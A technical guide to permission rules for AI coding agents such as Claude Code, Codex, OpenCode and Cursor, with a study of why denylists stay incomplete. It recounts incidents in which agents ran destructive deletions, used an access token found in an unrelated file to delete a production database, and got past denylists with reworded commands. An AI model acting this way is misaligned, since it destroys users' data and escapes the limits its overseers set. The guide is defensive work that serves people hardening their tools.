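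Someone used to Claude Code could easily write the reversed list, because Claude Code checks deny rules first. The patterns would all be correct and an ordinary push would give the expected prompt, so only a test with a forced push would reveal the mistake.

The build command matches none of the developer's rules, so its row shows the defaults. To make OpenCode prompt for it, the developer has to add an `ask` rule for `*` at the top of the list. Without that rule, the allow rule for `npm test` is redundant, because OpenCode would run the tests anyway.

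Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex all block the forced push when the option comes directly after `push`. If the option comes after the branch name, Claude Code and OpenCode still block it, but Codex prompts the developer because its forbidden pattern no longer matches. The developer can forbid all pushes in Codex and push by hand, or rely on reading the prompt, which is weaker protection late in a long session.

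Text matching can refuse commands that a rule wasn't meant to cover. Git accepts `-f` as a short form of `--force`, so a developer might add the pattern `git push *-f*` in Claude Code or OpenCode. That pattern also refuses the ordinary push in the table, because `login-fix` contains `-f`. Codex compares whole arguments, so adding `-f` as an alternative to `--force` in its pattern doesn't affect the branch name. On the other hand, the text patterns also catch `--force-with-lease`, which checks for other people's changes before overwriting the branch. Codex treats it as a different argument and prompts.

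The three products also differ in whether a saved approval can override an ask rule. In Claude Code and Codex, a saved allow rule can't. OpenCode's saved approvals can't override a deny rule, but their purpose is to stop prompts, so a user who answers "Allow always" to one push probably won't be asked about later pushes in that project.

OpenCode applies the last matching rule, while Claude Code and Codex apply the strictest one. If the patterns match the same commands, moving a list from OpenCode to either tool can make the result stricter but not looser. Moving rules in the other direction can loosen them, and so can moving them to Docker's agent software, which checks allow rules before ask rules. If a developer allows `git *` and requires a prompt for `git push *`, Docker's software runs pushes without a prompt until the developer narrows the allow rule.

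## Deny rules for destructive commands, tested on real deletions

Once the patterns are right, the developer still has to decide which commands to refuse and which to ask about. The accounts of three accidents from 2026 describe what the agent did and what it destroyed, so we can check whether rules a careful user might have written the day before would have stopped each one. These cases can't show how often rules work, because people rarely report the accidents that a rule prevented.

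Some deletions are easy to match with a deny rule. Docker retells a Reddit post from December 2025 in which Claude Code deleted a user's home directory with a single command while cleaning up an old repository. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes its agent running recursive delete commands because it assumed that a build folder "may not have been fully cleared". Most careful users would have a rule for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, or for its Windows equivalent. Such a rule covers the usual form of these commands, but the three cases below are harder to match.

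### A command that a deny rule would have matched

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that he managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration.

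Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and Grigorev's was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped it and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates, which the agent did one at a time with Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and didn't notice that Claude Code had unpacked it and replaced the current state file.

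The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. The file now included the course platform's database, network and servers. The database's automatic snapshots disappeared too. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

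In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he was running Claude Code in skip-permissions mode. In current versions, deny rules still apply in that mode, so `Bash(terraform destroy *)` would very probably have blocked the command. The agent would then have had to keep deleting resources individually or ask for help.

An ask rule would probably have failed, because Grigorev saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and thought it made sense. Before the agent unpacked the archive, the same command would have deleted only the duplicates. The new state file made the command dangerous, and a permission prompt wouldn't have shown what was in that file.

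Terraform has a better check of its own, which normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this step. He might well have noticed the database in that list, because earlier that evening he had stopped Terraform when he saw a surprisingly long list of new resources. A deny rule would have left him to run the command himself, and he would have seen Terraform's list unless he also skipped it.

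### A script that deleted 48,218 files

The second case involves files on a developer's own computer. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was told to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

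The old mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but here pointed to the live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code wrote its own cleanup script, which protected the top-level junctions but not those in nested folders. The script removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed git's stored copies and history, and the developer had no remote copy. TechRadar reports no recovery. Both articles rely on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and neither gives the permission settings.

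A deny rule for `rm -rf` wouldn't have matched, because the deletions happened inside the script.

An ask rule could have prompted the developer when the agent created the script and again when the agent ran it. The first prompt would have shown the code, but to catch the mistake, the developer would have had to notice that the code protected junctions only at the top level. That is easy to miss in a quick review, especially since the code did contain a safeguard. The second prompt would have shown little more than the script's name.

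### A deletion made with a valid token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk.

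The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to ask Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, to delete the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

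Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's approval settings were active. The project had explicit safety rules, but these were instructions to the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* traces the failure to the agent's production-level access.

A careful user's denylist might have included `rm -rf`, the commands that drop a database, and the deletion commands of Railway's command-line tool. None of these would have matched, because the agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, and put the instruction to delete in the contents of the request. Railway accepted the request because the token was valid.

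`terraform destroy` also deletes resources through requests to a cloud service, but the word `destroy` appears near the start of the command, where a pattern can match it. A deny rule for `curl` would have blocked the agent's request to Railway, but also every harmless download made with `curl`. It wouldn't have blocked other programs that could use the same token.

An ask rule for `curl` would have given Crane a fair chance to stop the deletion. The prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which had no obvious connection to the task. But it would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a user who assumed the volume belonged to staging might have approved. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had acted on the same assumption, although a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

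Rules work better when the agent reaches a service through an MCP server, because each operation then has its own tool name. Claude Code's deny and ask rules can include wildcards in these names. If a hosting company's server had a tool called `delete_volume`, the deny rule `mcp__hosting__delete_*` would block it and any other tool on that server whose name starts with `delete_`. The rule covers only calls through that server, so the agent could still use a token left on the disk to send requests directly to the service.

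### Choosing between deny, ask and allow

A deny rule suits a command that the agent never needs to run. It causes almost no inconvenience, since a developer who needs the command can run it by hand. An ask rule suits a command that is sometimes wanted, provided the prompt shows enough for the developer to tell a good call from a bad one. An allow rule suits a command whose effects the developer can undo.

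For a project that uses git, Terraform and the database tool Prisma, these criteria could lead to the following settings in Claude Code:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git commit *)", "Bash(terraform plan *)"],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(git clean *)",
      "Bash(npx prisma migrate *)",
      "Bash(terraform apply *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git push --force*)",
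      "Bash(git push * --force*)",
      "Bash(npx prisma migrate reset *)",
      "Bash(terraform destroy *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

**Uploads.** Developers often want an agent to run an ordinary `git push`, and the approval prompt may show the destination. Denying every push would leave work that exists on only one computer without a second copy. The developer who lost 48,218 files would still have had any that had been pushed to a remote repository. Forced pushes belong on the denylist because an agent seldom needs them.

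**Cleaning up.** Git can't restore the files that `git clean` deletes. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counts three separate reports of uncommitted work lost to destructive git commands between 25 April and 8 May 2026. `git clean` is still useful for removing old build output, so it suits an ask rule. The developer can have the agent run the preview before approving the command.

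**Database migrations.** The command to apply a migration looks the same whether the migration adds a column or deletes one, so the developer has to read the migration file before approving. Resetting a database deletes all its data, so a deny rule should block it. Claude Code doesn't remove `npx` from a command before checking it against the rules, so the pattern has to include it. A project's own reset script needs a separate rule.

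Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that the tools are at fault when an agent deletes data. In one of his examples, an agent responded to a warning about the database's structure by deleting 87 tables. Prisma 8, which Madden is promoting, has no reset command and verifies each step of a migration. Removing a dangerous command from the tool protects users who never wrote a rule for it, but an agent with full database access may still have other ways to delete data.

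**Infrastructure changes.** `terraform plan` shows proposed changes without making them. `terraform apply` makes them, including deleting resources that are no longer in the configuration, so a deny rule for `destroy` isn't enough. The permission prompt for a plain `terraform apply` doesn't show what will change. It is safer to have the agent save the plan to a file, and to read the plan yourself before approving the command that applies it. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made, which guards against a swapped state file like Grigorev's.

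A user may answer a prompt reasonably and still lose files. The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack* describes how the investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, delete temporary Office files on his wife's computer. The agent also deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, apparently while trying to rename it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB after asking Codex to move some source code to another drive. Neither user had asked for these deletions, so deny rules are useful even when a task sounds harmless.

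Refusing a command can also make an accident worse. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code was clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in India, when a faulty command began deleting the computer's files. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, which draws on the user's own report, a safety classifier twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop the deletion. The user shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that a denylist should not include commands that stop a running process.

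### A harmless command at the start of a line

An allow rule for a harmless command can be dangerous if the harness checks only how a line begins. In *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, an undated post on Cursor's forum, a user keeps infrastructure files in a folder called `tofu`, after OpenTofu, a program similar to Terraform. The user's agent has learned to run this line:

```shell
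cd tofu && tofu apply -auto-approve
```

The user says Cursor's allowlist matches the beginning of a command. An allow rule for `cd`, which only changes the current folder, would therefore also allow anything after it on the same line, including a change to live infrastructure that skips OpenTofu's confirmation. The agent could do this without bad intentions, since it normally works this way.

The post describes a risk the user noticed before allowing `cd`, and Cursor may have changed its matching since. In Claude Code, an allow rule for `cd` wouldn't approve a `tofu apply` that follows it. A developer can check how any product handles this by allowing `cd`, making sure no rule allows `npm test`, and asking the agent to run `cd docs && npm test`. If the tests run without a prompt, the allowlist shouldn't include `cd` or any other command that often comes first in a longer line.

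### What credentials and backups add

A credential with narrow rights limits the damage no matter how the agent words its command. `terraform plan` mostly needs to read the cloud account, so the agent can use a read-only credential while the developer keeps the one that can make changes. If Grigorev's agent had been limited to a read-only credential, Amazon would have refused the deletions even without a deny rule.

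Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how narrow PocketOS's token could have been. Crane created it to manage web domains and says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which users could restrict to one environment, but concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. A token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But these restrictions don't limit what a token can do within an environment, so if the domains belonged to production, a token that could manage them might still have been able to delete production data.

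Complete separation is safer but takes more work. Grigorev told Rootly that he would use different Amazon accounts for development and production if he had a larger team. Working alone, he decided against it. He gave the new site its own Terraform project and turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. Deletion protection blocks accidental deletions, but anyone with sufficient rights can turn it off, including an agent that holds the developer's full credential.

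Backups protect against deletions that deny rules don't stop, but only if the same deletion can't reach them. Grigorev's snapshots were deleted along with his database, and PocketOS's backups along with its volume. The git history that might have restored the 48,218 files was inside the folder the script was deleting. Grigorev and Davidov got their data back because Amazon and Apple had kept copies that the agents couldn't delete. Grigorev didn't know about Amazon's copy, and Davidov learned of Apple's 30-day retention only when he called for help.

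Whether a deletion can be undone may also depend on how the agent makes it. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the same deletion through the API was immediate. A developer who had tested the undo button in the dashboard could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that it was safe to let an agent delete volumes through the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

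Restoring a backup is the way to find out whether it works. Grigorev now has a program create a new database from the latest backup every night and run a simple query on it. He also keeps backups in separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Even with a working backup, a deletion still interrupts service. His platform was down for about a day, and PocketOS's customers could no longer see the bookings of people who were arriving to collect cars.

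## Why lists of forbidden commands are incomplete

A developer who denies `Bash(rm -rf *)` wants to prevent files from being deleted. But the harness has to decide before the command runs, when it has only the command's text, so it can't directly check whether files will be deleted. The rule therefore blocks only commands that match its pattern. The script that removed 48,218 live files didn't match it, and neither did the web request that deleted PocketOS's database.

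Many different commands can have the same effect. `npm test` and `npm run test` start the same script, and a standard Linux installation includes hundreds of programs whose functions overlap. A denylist has to cover every command that produces the unwanted effect, because an agent can use any that is missing. The same command can also have different effects. For example, `terraform destroy` deletes different resources depending on the state file. Analyzing the command text more closely can't fully solve either problem.

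### Complete and incomplete blocking

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define an effect as a change in the state of the machine. Two commands have the same effect if they bring about the same change, however differently they work. In simplified notation, let *E* be the set of all command lines that produce a certain effect on a particular machine, and let *D* be the set of all command lines that a denylist matches. There are three possibilities:

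| How the denylist treats the effect | In set notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it completely | *E* ⊆ *D*, and *E* isn't empty | The list matches every command line with this effect |
| Blocks it incompletely | *E* ∩ *D* ≠ ∅ and *E* ∖ *D* ≠ ∅ | The list matches at least one and misses at least one |
| Doesn't block it | *E* ∩ *D* = ∅ | The list matches none |

Suppose only five command lines on a machine can delete a certain file. A denylist that matches four of them, or just one, is incomplete because an agent can still delete the file with any command line the list misses.

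A list that denies every command is complete for every effect, but it leaves the agent unable to work. It is hard to cover *E* while denying few commands outside it. *E* also changes over time. New software or a script the agent writes can add commands to it, so a complete list may become incomplete even if nobody edits it.

### What 1,709 denylists leave out

Chen and Lin used these definitions to measure how complete people's rules are. They collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules, about eight per list, from the settings files of public GitHub projects. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They compared the lists with the programs in a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux, for seven file operations. They counted a program as missing from a list only after running it in a sandbox and confirming its effect.

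For each operation, they took the lists that block at least one way of performing it and calculated the share that miss another. Depending on the operation, this share was between 69.0% and 98.6%. They also counted how many commands a list would still need in order to block the operation completely:

| Operation | Further commands needed, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 | 200–222 |
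| Creating a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Writing to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Deleting a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing a file's owner | 11 | 7–12 |
| Changing a file's permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

Even the most thorough of these lists lacked 200 commands that can read files, only 22 fewer than the least thorough, so the extra effort brought its author little closer to a complete list. Blocking every such command would also make it hard for an agent to do its job, because many of them are everyday tools. A rule about a file's path is a more promising way to protect it than a list of the programs that can open it.

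At the other end of the table, an author who wants to stop changes to file permissions has to list about three more commands. A list can realistically cover every installed program that makes such changes, but it still wouldn't cover a program that the agent writes itself.

Popular projects, those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations. But only 11 lists came from these projects, so the difference may be due to chance. The share was above 44% for every operation in every popularity group, and above 46% for each of the three agents.

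Professionally maintained lists can be incomplete too. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a list to identify and ignore allow rules for commands that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin also examined this list, found an omission, and reported it to Anthropic.

#### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the omissions and consider two confirmed. The first is that the people who write the lists don't know the commands exist. The researchers ranked programs by how widely Debian users install them and found that lists were more likely to miss the less popular ones, though popularity made almost no difference for deletion commands.

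The second explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out programs with several uses. Of the programs in this comparison, 35 could perform more than one of the seven operations and 109 could perform only one. The typical multi-purpose program got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for a single-purpose one. This explanation is plausible because denying a program to prevent one use also blocks its other uses. But the count covers all seven operations, so a program that can perform several has more chances to get past a list, and the gap could appear even if no author left anything out on purpose.

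The researchers rejected a third explanation, that the relevant functions are hidden, after checking short public summaries of each program's common uses. Among programs whose summary mentions an operation, 40.1% were omissions, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a program whose summary doesn't mention deletion usually can't delete anything. Still, a list author who had read the summaries would have found many of the missing commands.

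Longer lists help with the first cause, but not with the second. Once the list's author decides that the agent needs a program, the list can't block the whole program. Its patterns have to match only the harmful uses, which depend on options and arguments, where patterns are least reliable.

#### What the study can't measure

Chen and Lin had to infer what each list's author wanted, and they assume that someone who blocks one way of deleting a file wants to block them all. Many authors may have wanted less. A developer who denies `rm -rf` because an agent once used it on the wrong folder may be satisfied with a rule that stops that from happening again. Chen and Lin count such a list as incomplete even if it does what its author intended.

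The seven operations also don't include network access, so the results don't show how well denylists keep an agent from uploading data or contacting a cloud service. PocketOS lost its database through that kind of action. The researchers probably didn't find every omission for the operations the study covers, so the true figures may be higher.

The agent may still ask the user to approve a command that the denylist misses. Chen and Lin expect this to help little because users approve most requests, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports their view.

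### Coverage of accidents and assurance against intent

Under Chen and Lin's definition, a list that misses one rare command is as incomplete as a list that misses nearly all of them. This standard suits an opponent who can choose how a command is worded. It is too strict for an agent that makes an honest mistake, because such an agent uses a few familiar forms again and again rather than picking a command line from *E* at random.

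Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 unwanted deletions over several years, and a one-line deny rule matches 970 of them. The rule might name only one of 55 programs on the machine that can delete files. It would then cover less than 2% of the programs but 97% of the attempts, so it would be well worth adding.

The company gets the full benefit of the rule only if the agent gives up after a refusal. An overeager agent may rewrite the command and try again. The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 deletions if the second attempt always gets past the rule, a pessimistic assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

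| Refusals after which the agent tries another form | Deletions the rule prevents | Deletions left to other controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 | 873 | 127 |
| 1 in 2 | 485 | 515 |
| All | 0 | 1,000 |

The last row resembles an agent that a prompt injection keeps steering towards the deletion. Even a rule that matched 99% of the usual forms would make no difference in that row, because one remaining form is enough. An attacker who has read the denylist may succeed on the first attempt. Chen and Lin assume that attackers have read it, which is realistic for a project that publishes its settings file, as every project in their sample did.

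The same rule can therefore cover most accidents but give no assurance against an agent that seeks the same effect by other means. A developer can estimate the coverage from transcripts by counting the agent's attempted deletions and checking how many the rule matches. If it matches all of 100 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share it misses, provided the agent keeps working as before. Logs can't provide a similar figure for deliberate evasion, because an attacker can choose wording that doesn't appear in them.

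### Why Cursor's users lost their denylist

Cursor used to offer a denylist. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, by tumeden, describes a common setup from July 2025, in which the agent ran commands automatically unless they were on a long list. The list included `npm`, because the agent kept starting the project's server when the user didn't want it to. The agent later put a variable assignment in front of the command, which kept the rule from matching, and started the server anyway.

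The user thought that the agent had found a way around the list. The variable assignment may have had an ordinary purpose, though. Its name suggests that it switched on part of the project's own software, and developers often start a server that way. If so, the rule failed to catch even an ordinary command from an agent that had no reason to disguise it. Claude Code avoids this failure by ignoring leading variable assignments when it checks deny rules. The user couldn't say how to reproduce the problem, so their report doesn't show how often it happened.

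In the same month, Backslash Security reported that the denylist could not reliably contain an agent and recommended the allowlist instead.

Cursor retired the denylist at about this time. When a user of version 1.3.0 complained that the agent was running commands without permission, a reply in positron's *Executes commands without permission* said that the denylist was being phased out and suggested checking the allowlist. Venom's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* also lists the switch from denylists to allowlists among that version's security changes. Neither source gives Cursor's reasons.

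Some users missed the denylist. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one user wants the agent to ask before every `rm` but run `ls` and `cd` freely. An allowlist that prompts by default can do most of this without a denylist if the user leaves `rm` off it. Another user in the thread objects that the agent could delete project files without approval while running in the sandbox. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project usually lets it delete the project's files too, so it protects the rest of the machine better than the work in progress.

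*Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)* makes a better argument for the old feature. The user who posted it likes the allowlist but also wants a denylist, mainly to block `git push`. Under the proposal, Cursor would refuse the whole command line if any part of it matched the denylist, and would tell the model so that it could try another approach or stop and ask. At the time, the user had to reject each push by hand, and the models often ignored written instructions not to push. An incomplete denylist is good enough for this purpose because it removes a prompt that the user always rejects, and if it misses a push, the user still sees the prompt and can refuse.

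Cursor's *Run Modes*, which includes changes up to October 2026, describes three modes and no denylist. Run Everything runs every tool call automatically. Allowlist mode runs listed actions without approval and lets the user turn on a sandbox for shell commands. Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, also runs listed actions immediately, but it runs other shell commands in the sandbox when possible and sends the remaining calls to a classifier. Separate protections can require approval before the agent deletes files or changes anything outside the workspace.

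Auto-review's closest equivalent to a denylist is a set of "block instructions" that the developer writes in plain English for the classifier. One of Cursor's examples requires approval for every command that modifies resources in Kubernetes, a system for running services on many machines. This instruction describes a command's effect, which no pattern can do. The classifier can also open a script to check what the script would change.

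The developer gives up predictability in return. A block instruction only makes the classifier more likely to block a command, and Cursor warns that the classifier can wrongly allow or wrongly block commands. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* calls the modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard boundary", a description that also fits the old denylist.

### Allowing everything except a few commands

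The developer in *Stop asking me* moved in the opposite direction from Cursor. The first version of that setup for Claude Code had more than 80 narrow allow rules, and prompts still kept interrupting the work. Approvals had also added 226 separate entries to one project's settings. In April 2026, the developer replaced all of this with `Bash(*)`, which allows every shell command, and three deny rules:

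```json
"deny": [
  "Bash(rm -rf /)",
  "Bash(rm -rf ~)",
  "Bash(rm -rf /*)"
]
```

Anthropic's documentation contradicts the developer's conclusion that Claude Code checks a compound command against the rules as a single unit, so that narrow rules can never approve it. A more likely cause of the prompts is Claude Code's safeguard for commands that change folders and then run git, since the example in the post does both. Anthropic has since relaxed that safeguard, so narrow rules may now work better than they did in the developer's test.

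Under the new setup, a harmful command that the denylist misses runs without a prompt. In the example of the 1,000 deletions, the rule misses 30 at the first attempt. Under the old setup, the developer would get a prompt for each of those 30, but under the new one they would all run. Every other kind of harm that a shell command can do also needs its own deny rule, because the developer has already approved everything that no rule blocks.

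Three rules are too few to make approving every other command safe. They are meant to prevent the loss of a whole disk or home directory, and the developer argues that everything else is recoverable, reviewable in git or confined to a development environment. The accidents in the previous section don't fit that description, and none of the three rules matches `terraform destroy`, the cleanup script or the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. The prompts also became intolerable to the developer during a production release, and `Bash(*)` approves deployments too.

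More deny rules would catch more accidents, and anyone who insists on `Bash(*)` should add them, but the study of 1,709 lists suggests that the result would still be far from complete. If there are too many prompts, it is safer to find out which part of a line causes them and keep the allowlist narrow. `Bash(*)` makes more sense in a disposable container that holds nothing of value and has no credentials for anything outside it.

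System administrators tried the same arrangement long before coding agents existed. The Unix program sudo lets a user run commands with another account's rights, usually the administrator's. Its configuration file can allow a user to run every command except those marked with an exclamation mark. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a recent copy of the manual, warns that this is "generally not effective" and calls such restrictions "advisory at best". An early edition, Subgraph's *Sudoers Manual*, cautioned that allowing all but a few commands "rarely works as intended". The practice remained common enough that the textbook *Absolute OpenBSD* has a section on it called "The Biggest sudo Mistake".

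The manual's reasoning also applies to agents. A user allowed to run almost any command can create a program that the exclusions don't cover, and an agent with `Bash(*)` routinely writes new programs as part of its job. The warning concerns people who want more power than the administrator meant to give them, so it applies fully to an agent that has been misled. It is too strong for an agent that is merely mistaken, which has no reason to get around the exclusions and may well respect an "advisory" restriction.

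Sudo has since gained a feature that also checks the programs a permitted program starts. Claude Code doesn't do this when it approves `npm test` by name. The feature helps, but according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, some programs don't work correctly with it, and it can't control which sensitive files someone reads or writes from within a shell. It also checks programs only when they start, and much of the possible harm happens inside a program that is already running.

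For a machine's operator, the manual's sample configuration lists permitted commands instead of forbidden ones. These are maintenance commands, such as those for backups, printing and shutting the machine down. If the administrator forgets to list a command, the operator has to ask for it.

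## Keeping an agent out of secret files

The denylists that Chen and Lin studied left out an average of 217 commands that can read a file, so listing the programs that can open a secret file is a poor way to protect it. Claude Code also has path rules, which name the file instead of the programs.

The usual file to protect is `.env`, which holds the passwords and access tokens a project needs to run. If the agent reads it, the contents become part of the conversation, which the harness sends to whoever runs the model. The agent may also copy a password into a log or a commit. Anthropic lists file reads among the actions that need no approval, so unless the developer adds a rule, no prompt appears when the agent opens a `.env` file in the project.

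### Three rules for four secrets

Suppose a developer keeps an online shop in `~/code/shop` and wants to protect secrets in four places:

```text
~/code/shop/.env
~/code/shop/services/mail/.env
~/code/shop/secrets/stripe.key
~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

The first two files hold passwords for the shop and its mail service. The third is a key for taking payments, and the fourth is the developer's personal key for logging in to servers. If the developer starts Claude Code in `~/code/shop`, three deny rules in the project's settings cover all four:

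```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)",
      "Read(secrets/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

A filename without a path matches at any depth, so `Read(.env)` also covers the mail service's copy. Anthropic's July sample settings contain `Read(./.env)`, which Anthropic elsewhere describes as matching the file in the current directory. `Read(.env)` is safer for a project with copies in subfolders.

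A developer can test these rules without risking a real password by putting a file with a made-up value in each location and asking Claude Code to read it. According to *claude code permissions*, Claude Code returns a permission-denied error for the file and omits it when asked to list the folder.

### Where a path pattern starts

The beginning of a pattern determines the folder from which Claude Code measures the rest, which Anthropic calls the anchor. There are four:

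| Pattern starts with | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | The root of the filesystem | `Read(//etc/shop/**)` |
| `~/` | The user's home directory | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` |
| `/` | A folder that depends on the settings file | `Read(/secrets/**)` |
| A name, or `./` | The current directory | `Read(secrets/**)` |

The third row is easy to misread, because almost everywhere else a path with a single leading slash starts at the root of the filesystem. A rule for `/Users/alice/file` doesn't protect that file, so the developer has to write `//Users/alice/file`. On Windows, drive C becomes `/c`, so `//c/**/.env` covers every `.env` file on that drive.

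In May, Anthropic's documentation described the single slash as the project root. The November page is more precise. In a project's own settings, the slash refers to the session's primary working directory, normally the folder where the developer started Claude Code. In personal settings, it refers to `~/.claude`.

Because of this difference, a rule can stop protecting files when it is moved to another settings file. Suppose the shop's settings contain `Read(/secrets/**)`, and the developer moves that line to `~/.claude/settings.json` to protect every project. The rule now blocks `~/.claude/secrets`, a folder that probably doesn't exist, and the agent can read the payment key without a prompt.

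For a personal rule that should apply inside every project, Anthropic recommends a path that starts with `//` or `~/`. The developer in the example could use these:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(//**/.env)",
      "Read(~/code/**/secrets/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

This version also works when the developer starts Claude Code in a subfolder. In a session started in `services/mail`, the project's `Read(.env)` rule wouldn't cover the shop's main `.env`, because the rule applies only to files at or below the current directory. It might not even load, because Anthropic says Claude Code reads the shared settings file from the session's primary working directory and doesn't look for one at the top of the repository.

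### One star, two stars and depth

In a shell rule, an asterisk matches any text. In a path rule, a single asterisk matches only within one part of the path, while two asterisks can match across folders. `Read(/config/*.key)` matches `config/mail.key` but not `config/live/mail.key`, and `Read(/config/**/*.key)` matches both.

The same pattern can also reach further in a deny rule than in an allow rule. This happens with a relative pattern that names a single folder, such as `secrets/**`. Suppose the mail service has a `secrets` folder of its own, and the patterns are in the project's settings:

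| Pattern | As an allow rule | As a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| `secrets/**` | Only the top folder | Both folders |
| `/secrets/**` | Only the top folder | Only the top folder |
| `services/mail/secrets/**` | Only the mail service's folder | Only the mail service's folder |
| `**/secrets/**` | Both folders | Both folders |

For shell commands, too, Claude Code's allow rules match less than its deny rules. With the leading slash in the second row, the deny rule no longer covers the mail service's folder.

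### Exceptions inside the denylist

Many projects also have files such as `.env.local` and `.env.production`, which `Read(.env)` doesn't match. `Read(.env.*)` covers them, but it also blocks `.env.example`, a template with placeholder values that an agent may well need. An allow rule can't restore access to the template, since deny rules come first. Path rules have another way to make an exception, which is a pattern in the denylist that starts with an exclamation mark:

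```json
"deny": [
  "Read(.env)",
  "Read(.env.*)",
  "Read(!.env.example)"
]
```

An exception applies only to rules listed before it in the same settings file, so a project can't use one to weaken a rule in the developer's personal settings. Claude Code reads exceptions relative to the current directory, so they have no effect on rules that start with `/`, `~/` or `//`, including the personal rules above.

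When a rule blocks a whole folder, an exception can't reopen part of it. If the developer denies `secrets/**` and then adds an exception for `secrets/public/**`, the public files stay blocked. Moving them out of `secrets` is simpler.

### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. The shop might contain a link called `deploy-key` that points to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, so the same key has one path inside the project and one outside. Claude Code checks both the path that the agent requested and the file it leads to:

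| What the pattern matches | Allow rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| The link and its target | Applies | Applies |
| Only the link | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Only the target | Doesn't apply | Applies |

An allow rule for the whole project therefore doesn't let the agent read the key through `deploy-key`, and the deny rule for `~/.ssh` blocks the attempt. Claude Code treats directory junctions on Windows the same way. When a file tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location Claude Code checked.

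Anthropic has had to repair Claude Code's deny-rule checks several times. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* describes an early flaw in which Claude Code didn't account for links when it checked deny rules, and lists 1.0.120 as the fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) covers a similar flaw, published in February, that let Claude Code read a denied file through a link. According to GCVE (2026), version 2.1.7 fixed it. Users without automatic updates had to install the fix themselves.

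Another gap affected deny rules whose path went through a linked folder. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule for `//etc/**` didn't block a file that the agent requested by its path under `/private/etc`.

### What a Read rule covers

A Read deny rule applies to more than the tool called Read. Claude Code also checks it in these situations:

- **Other file tools.** The built-in search tools, Grep and Glob, respect the rule, though Anthropic calls this a "best-effort attempt". The Edit and Write tools can't change a denied file or create one at that path.
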